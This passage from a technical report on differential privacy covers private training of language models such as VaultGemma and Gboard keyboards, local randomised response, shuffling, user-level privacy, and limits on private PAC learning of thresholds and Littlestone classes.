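Google used a refined version of these predictions to train VaultGemma, a model with about one billion parameters (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). The training data was the mixture Google had used for its Gemma 2 models, 13 trillion tokens of web documents, code and scientific articles. The researchers divided it into sequences of 1,024 tokens, packing short documents together and splitting long ones. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1·10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence.

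The mixture holds about 12.7 billion sequences. Training took 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, which is about four passes over the data, 53 trillion tokens in all and 3·10²³ operations by the formula above. The noise multiplier was 0.614, so the noise-batch ratio was

σ̄ = 0.614/517,989 ≈ 1.2·10⁻⁶.

VaultGemma has a billion parameters, so its noise vector has a length of about 1.2·10⁻⁶ · √10⁹ ≈ 0.04. That is about a tenth of the 0.44 in the earlier example of a million-parameter model trained on 50,000 records at ε = 8, even though VaultGemma has a thousand times as many parameters and a stricter ε.

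Computing power limited VaultGemma more than data did. With full batches on the same dataset, the noise formula gives a ratio of noise to batch size of about 8.6·10⁻⁸, 14 times lower than the actual one. The noise multiplier of 0.614 is close to the privacy wall at 0.5, so at the same batch size even unlimited text would have reduced the noise by only about a fifth. With batches of 1.7 million sequences, about three times the actual size, the formula gives the same ratio for only 0.9 billion sequences. That run would pass over its data about 185 times, and nobody has tested whether it would learn as much as a run on more varied text.

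The final training loss was within 1% of the prediction. This supports the method at one setting, with a different kind of language model from BERT, but does not test how the loss changes with dataset size.

The guarantee protects individual sequences, which are smaller units than documents or people. Some documents appear up to seven times in the mixture, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Adding the ε of each copy gives ε = 14 for a sequence that appears seven times. δ is about one divided by the number of sequences, but should ideally be far smaller. However, in tests on about a million samples of training text, the model never reproduced the next 50 tokens when given the first 50, while earlier non-private Gemma models sometimes did.

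### VaultGemma beside non-private models

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the last column gives the approximate score from guessing.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
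| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 25 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | 25 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 25 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 50 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – | 33 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 | 50 |
| TriviaQA (trivia without answer choices) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | 0 |

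VaultGemma scores below Gemma 3 on every test, and only slightly above chance on the harder science questions. The gap is widest in trivia, where an answer may appear in only a few training sequences. VaultGemma beats GPT-2 on three of the six tests they share. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as the non-private models of roughly five years earlier.

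These differences reflect more than the effect of privacy, because the models also differ in other ways. Gemma 3 is a later design with its own training data and recipe, and GPT-2 has 1.5 times as many parameters as VaultGemma and was trained on much older data. GPT-2 even scores higher than Gemma 3 on the harder science questions, which suggests that the evaluations differed somewhat. Ramesh and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B makes fewer factual errors than VaultGemma. The two models share a data mixture, but Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many parameters. Isolating the effect of privacy would require training the same model twice on the same sequences with the same computing power, once with clipping and noise and once without.

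OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of web text, or roughly 10 billion tokens, while VaultGemma was trained on more than a thousand times as much text to reach similar scores. This ratio probably overstates how much text a private model needs to reach GPT-2's level, because it also reflects VaultGemma's limited batch size.

Google described VaultGemma at its release in September 2025 as the largest open language model pretrained with differential privacy. In June 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), presented by Google engineers, still cited VaultGemma as the evidence that private training works at production scale. It also showed how to privately fine-tune Gemma models on a company's own data.

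### Private fine-tuning

Few organisations have text from a billion people. Based on McKenna and colleagues' predictions, a hospital group that pretrained a model on a million patients' notes at ε = 4 would get a loss of about 4.6, equivalent to choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. The realistic option is to start from a public model, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the public weights and trains small added matrices.

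In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Mellum on private Kotlin code from the software company JetBrains. Mellum is JetBrains's code-completion model and has 4 billion parameters. They trained the private model on 80,000 examples at ε ≈ 30 and the non-private model on 8 million.

| Model | Text overlap (ChrF++) | Score from a language-model judge | Longest matching run of lines |
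|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.3 | 0.676 | 0.532 |
| Private, 80,000 examples | 74.8 | 0.730 | 0.613 |
| Non-private, 8 million examples | 75.3 | 0.753 | 0.643 |

The private model gained 92% as much as the non-private one on text overlap and about 70% as much on the other two measures. Grigorenko and colleagues call the remaining differences statistically insignificant. That is plausible for text overlap, but the gaps on the other two measures are several times the reported uncertainty.

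Without a non-private model trained on the same 80,000 examples, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from privacy and how much from the smaller dataset. The first 80,000 examples may provide most of the benefit with or without noise, so the result does not show that private training needs a hundredth of the data. The private run also stopped at 80,000 examples because it had reached its privacy limit. Spreading the same training over all 8 million examples would give each one a much smaller chance of being in a batch, so with larger batches the engineers could probably have had both less noise and a smaller ε.

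A controlled comparison appears in *JUMP* (2026), a paper about attacks on diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several rounds. Every run used the same scientific papers and the same LoRA size, so only the privacy treatment differed. The paper reports perplexity on held-out text, which is e raised to the loss:

| Privacy budget (δ = 10⁻⁵) | Perplexity | Loss above the non-private model |
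|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 18.67 | 1.39 |
| ε = 10 | 7.89 | 0.53 |
| ε = 20 | 7.05 | 0.41 |
| Non-private | 4.66 | 0 |

Here the gap is large even at ε = 20. The LoRA matrices had an unusually high rank of 1,024, compared with 8 for the code model, and the noise might have harmed smaller matrices less. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that LoRA leaves a smaller gap than private training of every weight, but still loses several percentage points on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks.

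### How much data a match would take

None of these studies trained private and non-private language models on growing amounts of real data until their accuracy matched, so any figure for how much data private models need is an extrapolation.

For pretraining, the easier target is a non-private model of the same size. In McKenna and colleagues' table, a model with 330 million parameters trained on a billion sequences at ε = 4 reaches a loss within about 0.03 of the apparent floor of 1.20. By the noise formula, ε = 1 needs about 3.9 times as many sequences for the same noise, or about four billion. Without privacy, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 13 million sequences. By this comparison, private training needs about 80 times as many sequences at ε = 4 and 300 times as many at ε = 1. The true multiples for an equal loss are probably smaller, because a non-private model trained on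 13 million sequences would have a loss above 1.20.

It is harder to match the best non-private model that the same data could produce. A billion sequences of 512 tokens are enough to train a non-private model with about 25 billion parameters, 25 times the size of VaultGemma. By Wang and colleagues' measure, a private model that large would need about 2.2 times as much data as one with a billion parameters, for the same number of steps and the same useful share in each update. If the data requirement instead grew in proportion to the length of the noise vector, the model would need five times as much. With VaultGemma's batch size and number of steps, training would also take 25 times as many operations, and larger batches would add to that. Nobody has trained a private model near this size, so the measured results support these figures only up to about a billion parameters.

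The diffusion-model results give a rough estimate for fine-tuning, if more data has the same effect as a larger ε. At δ = 10⁻⁵, raising ε from 1 to 10 lowers the noise as much as using 8.6 times the data, and raising it from 10 to 20 is equivalent to a further 1.8 times. Over both steps, the gap in loss falls roughly as the data to the power −0.43, so halving the gap takes about five times as much data. If this trend continued, a model at ε = 10 would need a few hundred times as much data to come within 0.05 of the non-private model's loss. The trend might not continue, because theory for simpler models predicts that the gap falls faster once the noise is small, and more data would also improve the non-private model.

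## Noise added on the device, and people with many records

In the local model, each person in the health agency's survey randomises their own answer before sending it. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed this in the 1960s, before differential privacy existed, to deal with evasive answers in surveys (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013, *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*).

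### Randomised response

In Warner's randomised response, each person answers a yes/no question truthfully with probability t and gives the opposite answer otherwise. If t = e^ε/(1 + e^ε), either reply is at most e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under the other, which is ε-differential privacy with δ = 0. With this t, people tell the truth 73% of the time at ε = 1 and 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1.

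The agency knows t, so it can correct for the false answers. If a share p of the population has had the infection, the expected share of yes replies is (1 − t) + (2t − 1)p. The agency subtracts 1 − t from the observed share and divides by 2t − 1. The false answers add a variance of t(1 − t) to each reply, and the division magnifies it to t(1 − t)/(2t − 1)², which simplifies to e^ε/(e^ε − 1)². Altogether,

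variance of the estimate = p(1−p)/n + e^ε/((e^ε − 1)²·n).

When noise is added on the device, the sampling and privacy terms both fall as 1/n, whereas in the central model the privacy term falls as 1/n². Each additional person adds more noise, so the noise on the count grows as √n, like sampling error, and the ratio between the two stays the same as n increases.

The local method therefore needs a fixed multiple of the non-private sample, 1 + e^ε/((e^ε − 1)²·p(1−p)). For p = 0.5 the multiple is about 4.7 at ε = 1 and 401 at ε = 0.1. The central model needs a limited number of extra people instead:

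| Target standard error | Non-private n | Central model, ε = 0.1 | Local model, ε = 1 | Local model, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 337 | 468 | 40,100 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 3,137 | 11,700 | 1.0 million |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | 250,797 | 1.17 million | 100 million |

Rare answers make the multiple larger. If only 1% of people would say yes, it is about 94 at ε = 1 and 10,000 at ε = 0.1.

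A large ε nearly removes the penalty, but it also removes most of the protection. At ε = 8 the multiple is 1.001, and only about one reply in 3,000 is false, so the agency has nearly all the true answers. Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2026), in *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions*, think the loss of accuracy is probably why many real deployments choose large ε. They also note that allowing δ > 0 does not improve accuracy in the local model, whereas in the central model it greatly reduces the sample needed to estimate many averages at once.

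### The cost on harder problems

No way of randomising the answers avoids the fixed multiple. Suppose the share of yes answers is 1/2 in one population and 1/2 + h in another. Without privacy, each answer carries information of order h² about which population it came from, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average logarithm of the ratio between a reply's probabilities in the two populations). Duchi and colleagues prove that any ε-private randomisation with ε below 1 reduces this to at most order ε²h². So n replies carry at most about nε²h², which has to reach roughly 1 before anyone can tell the populations apart. The smallest detectable difference is therefore of order 1/(ε√n), which randomised response achieves. In effect, privacy cuts the sample from n to at most nε², up to a constant factor.

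For many problems with d unknown quantities, adding noise on the device reduces the effective sample from n to nε²/d. Suppose the agency asks which of 100 equally common blood-group variants each person has. *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds*, by Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, analyses a version of randomised response in which each person sends 100 yes/no answers, one per variant, and flips each with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)), which is 38% at ε = 1. At that ε, the method needs about 400 times as many people as a non-private survey to reach the same total squared error, and no locally private method has a better rate. In the central model, adding Laplace noise to the 100 shares would require at most about 800 extra people.

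On some problems the multiple grows as the accuracy target gets stricter. One is estimating a probability density whose slope has a known limit, where the squared error falls as n^(−2/3) without privacy and as (nε²)^(−1/2) in the local model. Ignoring constants, at ε = 1 a squared error of 0.01 takes 1,000 people without privacy and 10,000 with it, while a squared error of 0.0001 takes 1 million and 100 million. The multiple grows faster for averages of heavy-tailed data. If only the variance is bounded, the squared error is 1/n without privacy and 1/(ε√n) in the local model, so at ε = 1 a typical error of 0.01 takes 10,000 people without privacy and 100 million with it. In the central model, the multiple for such data was 1/ε at every accuracy.

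Entropy is another hard case for the local model, although in the central model privacy adds only a negligible share of samples when there are many categories. *Functional Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (Issartel, 2026) shows that with S categories and ε below 1, the best possible squared error in the local model is of order S²/(nε²) once nε² exceeds S², apart from logarithmic factors. Without privacy, it is of order 1/n for large n. So with 100 categories, the private sample has to be at least about 10,000 times as large to reach the same error, ignoring constants and logarithms.

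The extra factor comes from rare categories. Without privacy, the error in a category's estimated share shrinks along with the share, so only categories with a share below about 1/n are too rare to measure. Noise on the device adds an error of about 1/(ε√n) to every share, however small. Up to S categories can have shares below this level, each adding an error of that size to the entropy, for a total of up to about S/(ε√n). Even with S fixed, the entropy of small shares introduces a factor of log²(nε²), so the multiple keeps growing slowly with n. Issartel proves these limits for methods in which people randomise their answers without seeing anyone else's replies.

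### Shuffling and secure aggregation

Randomised response needs many of these extra people because the analyst can see who sent which reply. If a separate party, the shuffler, removes the names and mixes the replies, the analyst learns only how many people said yes, and everyone's false answers help to hide each person. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, about 35 false answers in the whole survey are enough, whether it has a thousand people or a million. They add a variance of about 35 to the count. At p = 0.5, offsetting this takes at most about 140 extra people, close to the number needed for Gaussian noise in the central model. Under randomised response alone, a survey that needs a million people without privacy would need 3.7 million more.

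This requires trust in the shuffler. In the survey of a million, each person lies with a probability of only 0.000035, which gives each reply a local guarantee of about ε = 10. If the shuffler passes the names on, hardly any protection is left.

Secure aggregation replaces the shuffler with cryptography. In a typical protocol, each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its message and the other subtracts. Each message looks random, but the random numbers cancel in the sum, so the server learns only the sum. Each phone can then add a small share of the noise. If the total should have variance σ², each of n phones adds noise with variance σ²/n, which is far too little to protect a single message but enough to protect the sum. The total noise is the same as in the central model. Some extra error remains because phones must round their values to whole numbers, which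 also raises the sensitivity slightly.

Another option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server that can prove to outsiders which program it runs. Google has combined this hardware with secure aggregation in a new protocol, described in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026).

### People with many records

A phone user types thousands of sentences, so the privacy guarantee should cover everything a person contributed, not just each sentence. The simplest way to do this is to give each of a person's m records a privacy budget of ε/m. With n people and records between −B and B, the noise on the average is then of order B/(nε), so collecting more records per person doesn't reduce it.

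Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with User-Level Privacy*, do better by averaging each person's records first. If the records are independent draws from one population, a person's average usually lies within about B/√m of the population mean. The algorithm privately finds an interval of about that width that contains nearly all the personal averages, much as Karwa and Vadhan's search does for single records, clips the averages to it and adds noise. One person can now move the result by only about B/(n√m). Ignoring constants and logarithms, and setting B = 1, the two errors are

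sampling error 1/√(nm), privacy error 1/(nε√m).

Their ratio is 1/(ε√n), which does not depend on m. More records per person reduce both errors and the absolute gap between them, but the private estimate stays the same percentage worse. At a fixed ε, only more people reduce that percentage. For vectors with d coordinates and length at most 1, the privacy error is √d times larger and the ratio is √(d/n)/ε. Levy and colleagues find the same pattern for convex models with smooth losses, so the threshold d/ε² in the earlier sections becomes a number of people rather than records.

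Solving for n shows that privacy requires at most about d/ε² extra people to reach a fixed accuracy, whatever m is. With d = 100 and ε = 1, that limit is around 100 people. If a given accuracy without privacy takes a million people with one record each, it takes 10,000 people with 100 records each, or 1,000 people with 1,000 records each. Privacy adds roughly 100 people in each case, which is 0.01% of the first group and almost 10% of the last. A study that collects many records from few people therefore has more trouble matching its non-private version than one that collects a few records from many people.

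These results have conditions:

- The records must have a known bound, and each person's records must be independent draws.
- Everyone's records must come from the same distribution, or from distributions that are very nearly the same.
- There must be enough people to find the interval privately, at least on the order of √(d·ln(1/δ))/ε, times a logarithmic factor that grows slowly with m.

Real people don't meet the second condition. One person writes mostly about football and another about nursing, so their personal averages differ no matter how much they type. If these long-run averages have a standard deviation of b across people, then once m is large enough, the sampling error levels off at about b/√n and the privacy error at about b/(nε). Levy and colleagues conclude that however much people differ, it is better to collect data from more people than to collect more records from each.

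The third condition cannot be dropped altogether. Levy and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of people n, the error stays above a floor of order e^(−εn) even if everyone supplies unlimited records. At ε = 0.1, the floor is negligible with 1,000 people, but with ten people it is about a third of the error of blind guessing, up to constants.

### Phone keyboards

Keyboards that predict the next word are the best-documented case of private training on people's own data. Developers usually train them by federated learning. The server sends the current model to a group of phones, each phone improves it on its own text and sends back the change, and the server averages the changes. Clipping each phone's whole change and adding noise to the sum protects all the text on a phone as a unit, whereas VaultGemma's guarantee covers individual sequences.

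In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) trained a next-word model on a public dataset of 763,430 users. It reached 17.49% accuracy at ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹, compared with 17.62% without noise or clipping. The private run used about 5,000 users per round instead of 100 and took roughly 60 times the computation. With smaller privacy budgets, accuracy fell to 17.04% at ε = 2.3 and 16.33% at ε = 2.0.

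They also calculated that the same run on 100 million users, 131 times as many, would have had ε = 1.2, a fourfold reduction. The reduction is small relative to the increase in users because the cohort stayed at 5,000 and the noise multiplier at 1, near the privacy wall.

Google then used the method for its Gboard keyboard, deploying more than twenty language models with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*). Phones can take part only when they are charging and on an unmetered network, so the server cannot choose them at random and loses the privacy benefit of random batches. Google instead used noise that is correlated across rounds and limited how often each phone could take part. Each round had at least 6,500 phones and a noise multiplier of 7.

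A larger population lets each phone wait longer before it takes part again. With 6,500 phones per round, the wait can be at most about 128 rounds in a population of 830,000, but more than 2,000 in a population of 15 million. The table shows five of the next-word models. The privacy budget is given as ρ (zCDP) and covers all the data on one phone. The last column is the change in how often users picked a suggestion in live tests.

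| Model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most rounds per phone | ρ | Replaced model | Suggestions picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | word-count model | +3.99% |
| German | 3.24 million | 930 | 4 | 0.48 | word-count model | +8.28% |
| English (India) | 7.72 million | 1,290 | 6 | 1.14 | non-private network | +0.19% |
| English (US), secure aggregation | 15 million | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | non-private network | −0.30% |
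| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | non-private network | +0.18% |

The smallest population has the weakest guarantee, even though its model trained for the fewest rounds. Among the others, the relation between population size and guarantee is loose, because the engineers had only rough control over how often phones returned. In the last three rows, the private networks are about as useful as the non-private ones they replaced. No deployed system in this report has come closer to a match. The comparison is not controlled, though, and the private models were first trained on public web text, which Xu and colleagues report saved about 1,000 rounds. The guarantee does not cover that text or count the privacy loss from a modest amount of tuning. It is also per device, so ρ is four times as large for someone with two phones.

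Xu and colleagues also tested whether accuracy depends only on the ratio of noise to cohort size. On more than three language tasks, runs with 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54 were about as accurate as runs with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. The larger cohort gives far better privacy for the same accuracy, provided the population is large enough to supply it.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google Research announced in October 2026. Phones now upload their encrypted training data, and only programs that Google has published in a public log can decrypt it, inside trusted execution environments. Training happens on the server. This is close to the central model, except that outsiders can check the code and Google's staff cannot read the data. The protection now depends on the hardware, which has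 known weaknesses.

Having all the data in one place before training starts lets the program space out each phone's contributions evenly. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the old system used some phones up to 8 times, with as few as 561 rounds between uses. The new system used each phone at most 3 times, at least 1,822 rounds apart, which lowered the noise multiplier required for a privacy budget of ρ = 0.232 from 9.54 to 5.16. The new system also reaches more phones. For a Japanese model, the old system trained on 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available at some point over 38 days, while the new one collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it.

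Google compared an English model from the new system with the one already in use, in a live test with 3.5 million phones in each arm. The new model had ρ = 0.215 and the old one had ρ = 0.641. By the conversion used earlier, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the guarantee improved from ε ≈ 8.3 to ε ≈ 4.7. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected were about the same in both arms, and the new model trained in three weeks instead of two months.

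The old model in that test was itself private, so the result shows that a better training schedule can strengthen the privacy guarantee with no loss in quality visible to users, but it doesn't measure the gap to a model trained without noise. Daly and colleagues have also trained only small models on the new system so far, with at most 10 million parameters, a hundredth of the size of VaultGemma.

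## Tasks where privacy multiplies the sample size or makes learning impossible

Adding noise on each person's device multiplies the sample size needed for almost every task. Some tasks need many more samples even when a trusted party holds all the data. One is learning a cutoff that sorts cases into two groups, such as the blood pressure above which a patient is high risk. Without privacy, about 30 examples are enough to find a cutoff that misclassifies at most 10% of new patients, with 95% confidence. With privacy, the number depends on how finely the readings are recorded, and if a reading can be any real number, no sample size is enough.

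### Learning a rule from examples

The standard model of such tasks is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The learner knows a class of possible rules, one of which, the target, produces the labels. The learner receives n labelled examples from an unknown distribution and must, with probability at least 1 − β, output a rule that misclassifies at most a share α of new cases from the same distribution. The same n must work for every distribution and every target in the class.

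A simple learner sets the cutoff at the smallest reading labelled "high risk" in the sample. Its error exceeds α only if the sample includes no one from the fraction α of the population just above the true cutoff. With n examples, the chance of that is (1 − α)^n, which falls below 5% at about 30 examples when α = 0.1.

Without privacy, a class of rules is learnable exactly when its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to that dimension, however many rules the class contains. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1 because they can label one point either way, but no cutoff can label the lower of two points "high" and the higher one "low". Linear rules with d features have a VC dimension of d + 1.

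### Choosing privately from a finite list

Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, show that any finite class can be learned with differential privacy, even with δ = 0. Their learner uses the exponential mechanism, a general method for making a private choice from a list. It counts the mistakes each rule makes on the training data, then picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to

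exp(−ε · mistakes/2).

Replacing one record changes each rule's count by at most 1, so it changes each weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum of the weights also changes by at most that factor. Each rule's probability is its weight divided by this sum, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

The choice is accurate because good rules have much larger weights. A rule with k more mistakes than the best one has a weight e^(−εk/2) times as large. If the class has H rules, all the rules that are at least this bad together have a probability of at most H·e^(−εk/2). This equals β when

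k = 2(ln H + ln(1/β))/ε.

The number of extra mistakes does not depend on n. With 64-bit numbers there are 2⁶⁴ possible cutoffs, so ln H is about 44, and at ε = 1 and β = 0.05 the private rule makes at most about 95 more mistakes than the best one. Keeping the extra mistakes below 10% of the training data takes roughly 1,000 records.

When the target labels every example correctly, the private sample size is of order (ln H + ln(1/β))/(εα). Kasiviswanathan and colleagues conclude that privacy rarely makes the amount of data needed for learning infeasible. If some algorithm can learn a class from a moderate number of examples and its output is short, a private learner also needs only a moderate number. The private learner may take exponential time because it must score every rule.

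The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, but the non-private sample size depends only on the VC dimension. For an infinite class, the bound gives no guarantee.

### How the sample grows with the number of possible cutoffs

Researchers have studied cutoffs, usually called thresholds, more closely than any other class. Let X be the number of possible values on the scale. Under pure privacy, the number of examples must grow as log X, which the exponential mechanism achieves. Approximate privacy reduces this to log* X, the number of times you must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from X, to get a result of at most 1. For 64-bit numbers the sequence is 2⁶⁴, 64, 6, 2.6, 1.4, 0.5, so log* X is 5. Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018), in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, prove that learning thresholds takes at least order log* X examples. Cohen, Lyu and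 colleagues (2022), in *Õptimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization*, give an algorithm that matches this bound up to smaller factors.

| Guarantee | Growth of the sample size | 64-bit numbers, before constants |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | constant | 1 |
| Approximate (δ > 0) | log* X | 5 |
| Pure (δ = 0) | log X | 64 |

Cohen and colleagues study a simpler task that is equivalent to learning a cutoff. Given n numbers, the algorithm must output any value between the smallest and the largest. Without privacy, it can output any of the numbers. A private algorithm cannot simply output someone's number, and it may not know where on the scale the numbers are.

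Their algorithm arranges all possible values as the leaves of a binary tree and chooses a path from the top down towards a cluster of data. It then replaces each number with the level at which that number leaves the path. A tree with 2⁶⁴ leaves has only 64 levels, so the algorithm now has to find a value between the smallest and largest of a set of levels. Repeating the step reduces the scale from 64 to about 6 and so on, and log* counts these repetitions. Each round sets aside some data points to convert the resulting level back into a value on the original scale.

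Earlier algorithms had much larger sample bounds. The first one for approximate privacy had a bound of about 8^(log* X), which is 32,768 for 64-bit numbers, compared with 64 for pure privacy. Later bounds of 2^(log* X) and (log* X)^1.5 give 32 and 11. The last improvement, by Cohen and colleagues, came mostly from a better privacy analysis. They show that if the algorithm randomises the sizes of the groups it sets aside, the privacy loss hardly grows with the number of rounds, because each point belongs to only one group.

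The gap between 5 and 64 may disappear once constants are included. In each round the algorithm sets aside three groups of at least about ln(1/δ)/ε points. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, five rounds use about 200 points. The exponential mechanism can solve the same task with about 190 points and δ = 0, with a 5% chance of failure.

### Why no private learner works on the real line

Because log* X grows without limit as X does, no fixed sample size is enough to learn cutoffs on the real line. This holds even if the learner may output any function, not only a cutoff. Alon and colleagues prove this by showing that an accurate learner's output would reveal the position of a single example.

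Suppose a private learner uses m examples. Ramsey's theorem guarantees that any large enough set of numbers has a subset on which the probability that the learner's output labels x "high" depends almost entirely on how many training examples lie below x. An accurate learner has to raise this probability from at most about 1/3 among the low values to at least about 2/3 among the high ones. The probability can change appreciably only where x passes one of the m training examples, so it jumps by at least 1/(4m) at one of them.

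If that one example moves within the gap between its two neighbours, the jump moves with it. All the resulting datasets differ in a single record, so a private learner must have nearly the same output distribution for all of them. But someone who ran the learner on one of these datasets on the order of m² log m times could average the outputs and find the jump by binary search. Under the privacy guarantee, that many runs can distinguish at most 2^(c·m² log² m) positions for some constant c, so the learner cannot be private if the gap has more positions than that.

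On the real line, the gap can have as many positions as the proof needs. On a finite scale, the regular subset has only about as many points as the number left after applying the logarithm to X m times in a row, which gives the lower bound of log* X.

Many other classes contain cutoffs and so have the same problem. A linear classifier with one feature is a cutoff, for example, so no private learner exists for linear classifiers on real-valued features. Alon and colleagues note an exception for data with a large margin, where typical points lie well away from the boundary between the two groups. The boundary can then move slightly without changing any labels, so the learner does not need to find its exact position.

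### Which classes are privately learnable

A game that doesn't involve privacy determines which classes can be learned under approximate privacy. In each round, an adversary names a point, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary announces the correct label. The adversary can choose the labels as the game goes on, but at least one rule in the class must fit all of them. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the number of mistakes the adversary can force even the best learner to make.

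When the task is to learn a cutoff on a scale of X values, the adversary asks about the middle of the range where the cutoff could still be and declares the learner's prediction wrong. Each round halves the range, so the Littlestone dimension is about log₂ X, or 64 for 64-bit numbers. On the real line the adversary can continue forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is 1.

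Alon and colleagues proved that a privately learnable class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, because a class of dimension d always contains a copy of the cutoff problem with about log d values. Mark Bun, Roi Livni and Shay Moran proved the converse in 2020, as Joseph (2020) recounts in *Differentially Private PAC Learning*. They showed how to turn a good strategy for the game into a learner that often outputs exactly the same rule on different samples. An analyst can make such a learner private by running it on separate blocks of data, as in Smith's method for regression, but privately publishing the most common output instead of an average.

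The equivalence determines whether some finite sample is enough, and recent work has bounded how large that sample must be. The first general bound was doubly exponential in the Littlestone dimension d. Later results lowered it to about d⁶ and then d⁵, and *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026) lowers it to order d log d for fixed accuracy and privacy. Some classes need many fewer examples for private learning than these bounds suggest. One is the class of rules that label a point by whether it lies in an unknown subspace of dimension at most d. Its VC and Littlestone dimensions are both d, and Moran and Yan prove that private learning takes a number of examples proportional to d, the same growth as without privacy.

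For cutoffs, whose Littlestone dimension d is about log X, the private sample size grows only like log* d. Several researchers had therefore conjectured that a sample polynomial in the VC dimension and log* d would always be enough, which would make the extra data needed for privacy tiny in practice. Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) disprove this in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* by constructing classes with VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension d for which any learner with ε = 1 and δ = n^(−1.1) needs order d log d examples. Without privacy, a constant number is enough for these classes, so the ratio of private to non-private sample size has no upper limit.

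Their construction hides a chain of L − 2 sets, each contained in the next, and each informative example names one of them. They show that an accurate classifier could be used to name an element of the largest set. Without privacy, one informative example is enough for that, because every element of the named set also belongs to the largest one. A private method needs more. Without the examples that name one particular set, that set could equally well be any of (L − 1)⁴ candidates, each adding different elements to the chain. The method would then have at most a 1 in (L − 1)⁴ chance of naming one of the elements that this set adds. Restoring N examples can raise that chance by a factor of at most about e^N. To succeed overall, the method therefore needs a number of examples per set that grows like log L, so the total grows like L log L.

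For pure privacy, the Littlestone dimension gives only a lower bound on the number of examples needed. According to Joseph, some classes of dimension 2 need an unlimited number of examples when δ = 0 but only a constant number when δ > 0. The number also depends on whether the learner must output a rule from the class. Suppose each rule labels exactly one of 2⁶⁴ account numbers as fraudulent. A pure private learner that must output one of these rules needs a number of examples proportional to 64/ε, but a constant number is enough if it may output any function.

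### How this fits with the convergence results

In the sections on averages and regression, more data usually closed the gap. Smith's theorem, for example, covers regression coefficients but keeps the population fixed while n grows. PAC learning requires one sample size that works for every population, including those chosen to be hard for that particular algorithm.

The gap also closes for cutoffs if the population stays fixed. An analyst could start with 1,000 candidate cutoffs on a limited range, then widen the range and place the candidates closer together as the sample grows. If the number of candidates grows slowly enough, the exponential mechanism's extra mistakes become a negligible share of n, and the error shrinks to zero for any one population. But at every sample size, the method is no better than guessing for some populations, because all their readings lie between two neighbouring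 candidates. Similarly, when estimating heavy-tailed averages, no single schedule for raising the cap works for every population.

By contrast, Karwa and Vadhan's algorithm can privately locate the mean of Gaussian data anywhere on the real line when δ > 0, because some bin one standard deviation wide always holds a large share of the data. In PAC learning, data can cluster at any scale, so no fixed set of bins works for every distribution.

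Whether the gap closes also depends on whether a cutoff can separate the two groups perfectly. If none can, the non-private learner's excess error falls like 1/√n, while the 95 additional mistakes on 64-bit data add at most 95/n. With a million records these are roughly 0.1 and 0.01 percentage points, so the gap closes as it does for a plain average. If a perfect cutoff exists, the non-private error is about 1/n, and the private error can be up to about 95 times as large at every sample size. Similarly, with imperfect labels, Moran and Yan's learner needs about VC/α² examples plus a privacy term of order d log d/(εα), up to logarithmic factors, and the privacy term becomes small relative to the first term as α shrinks.

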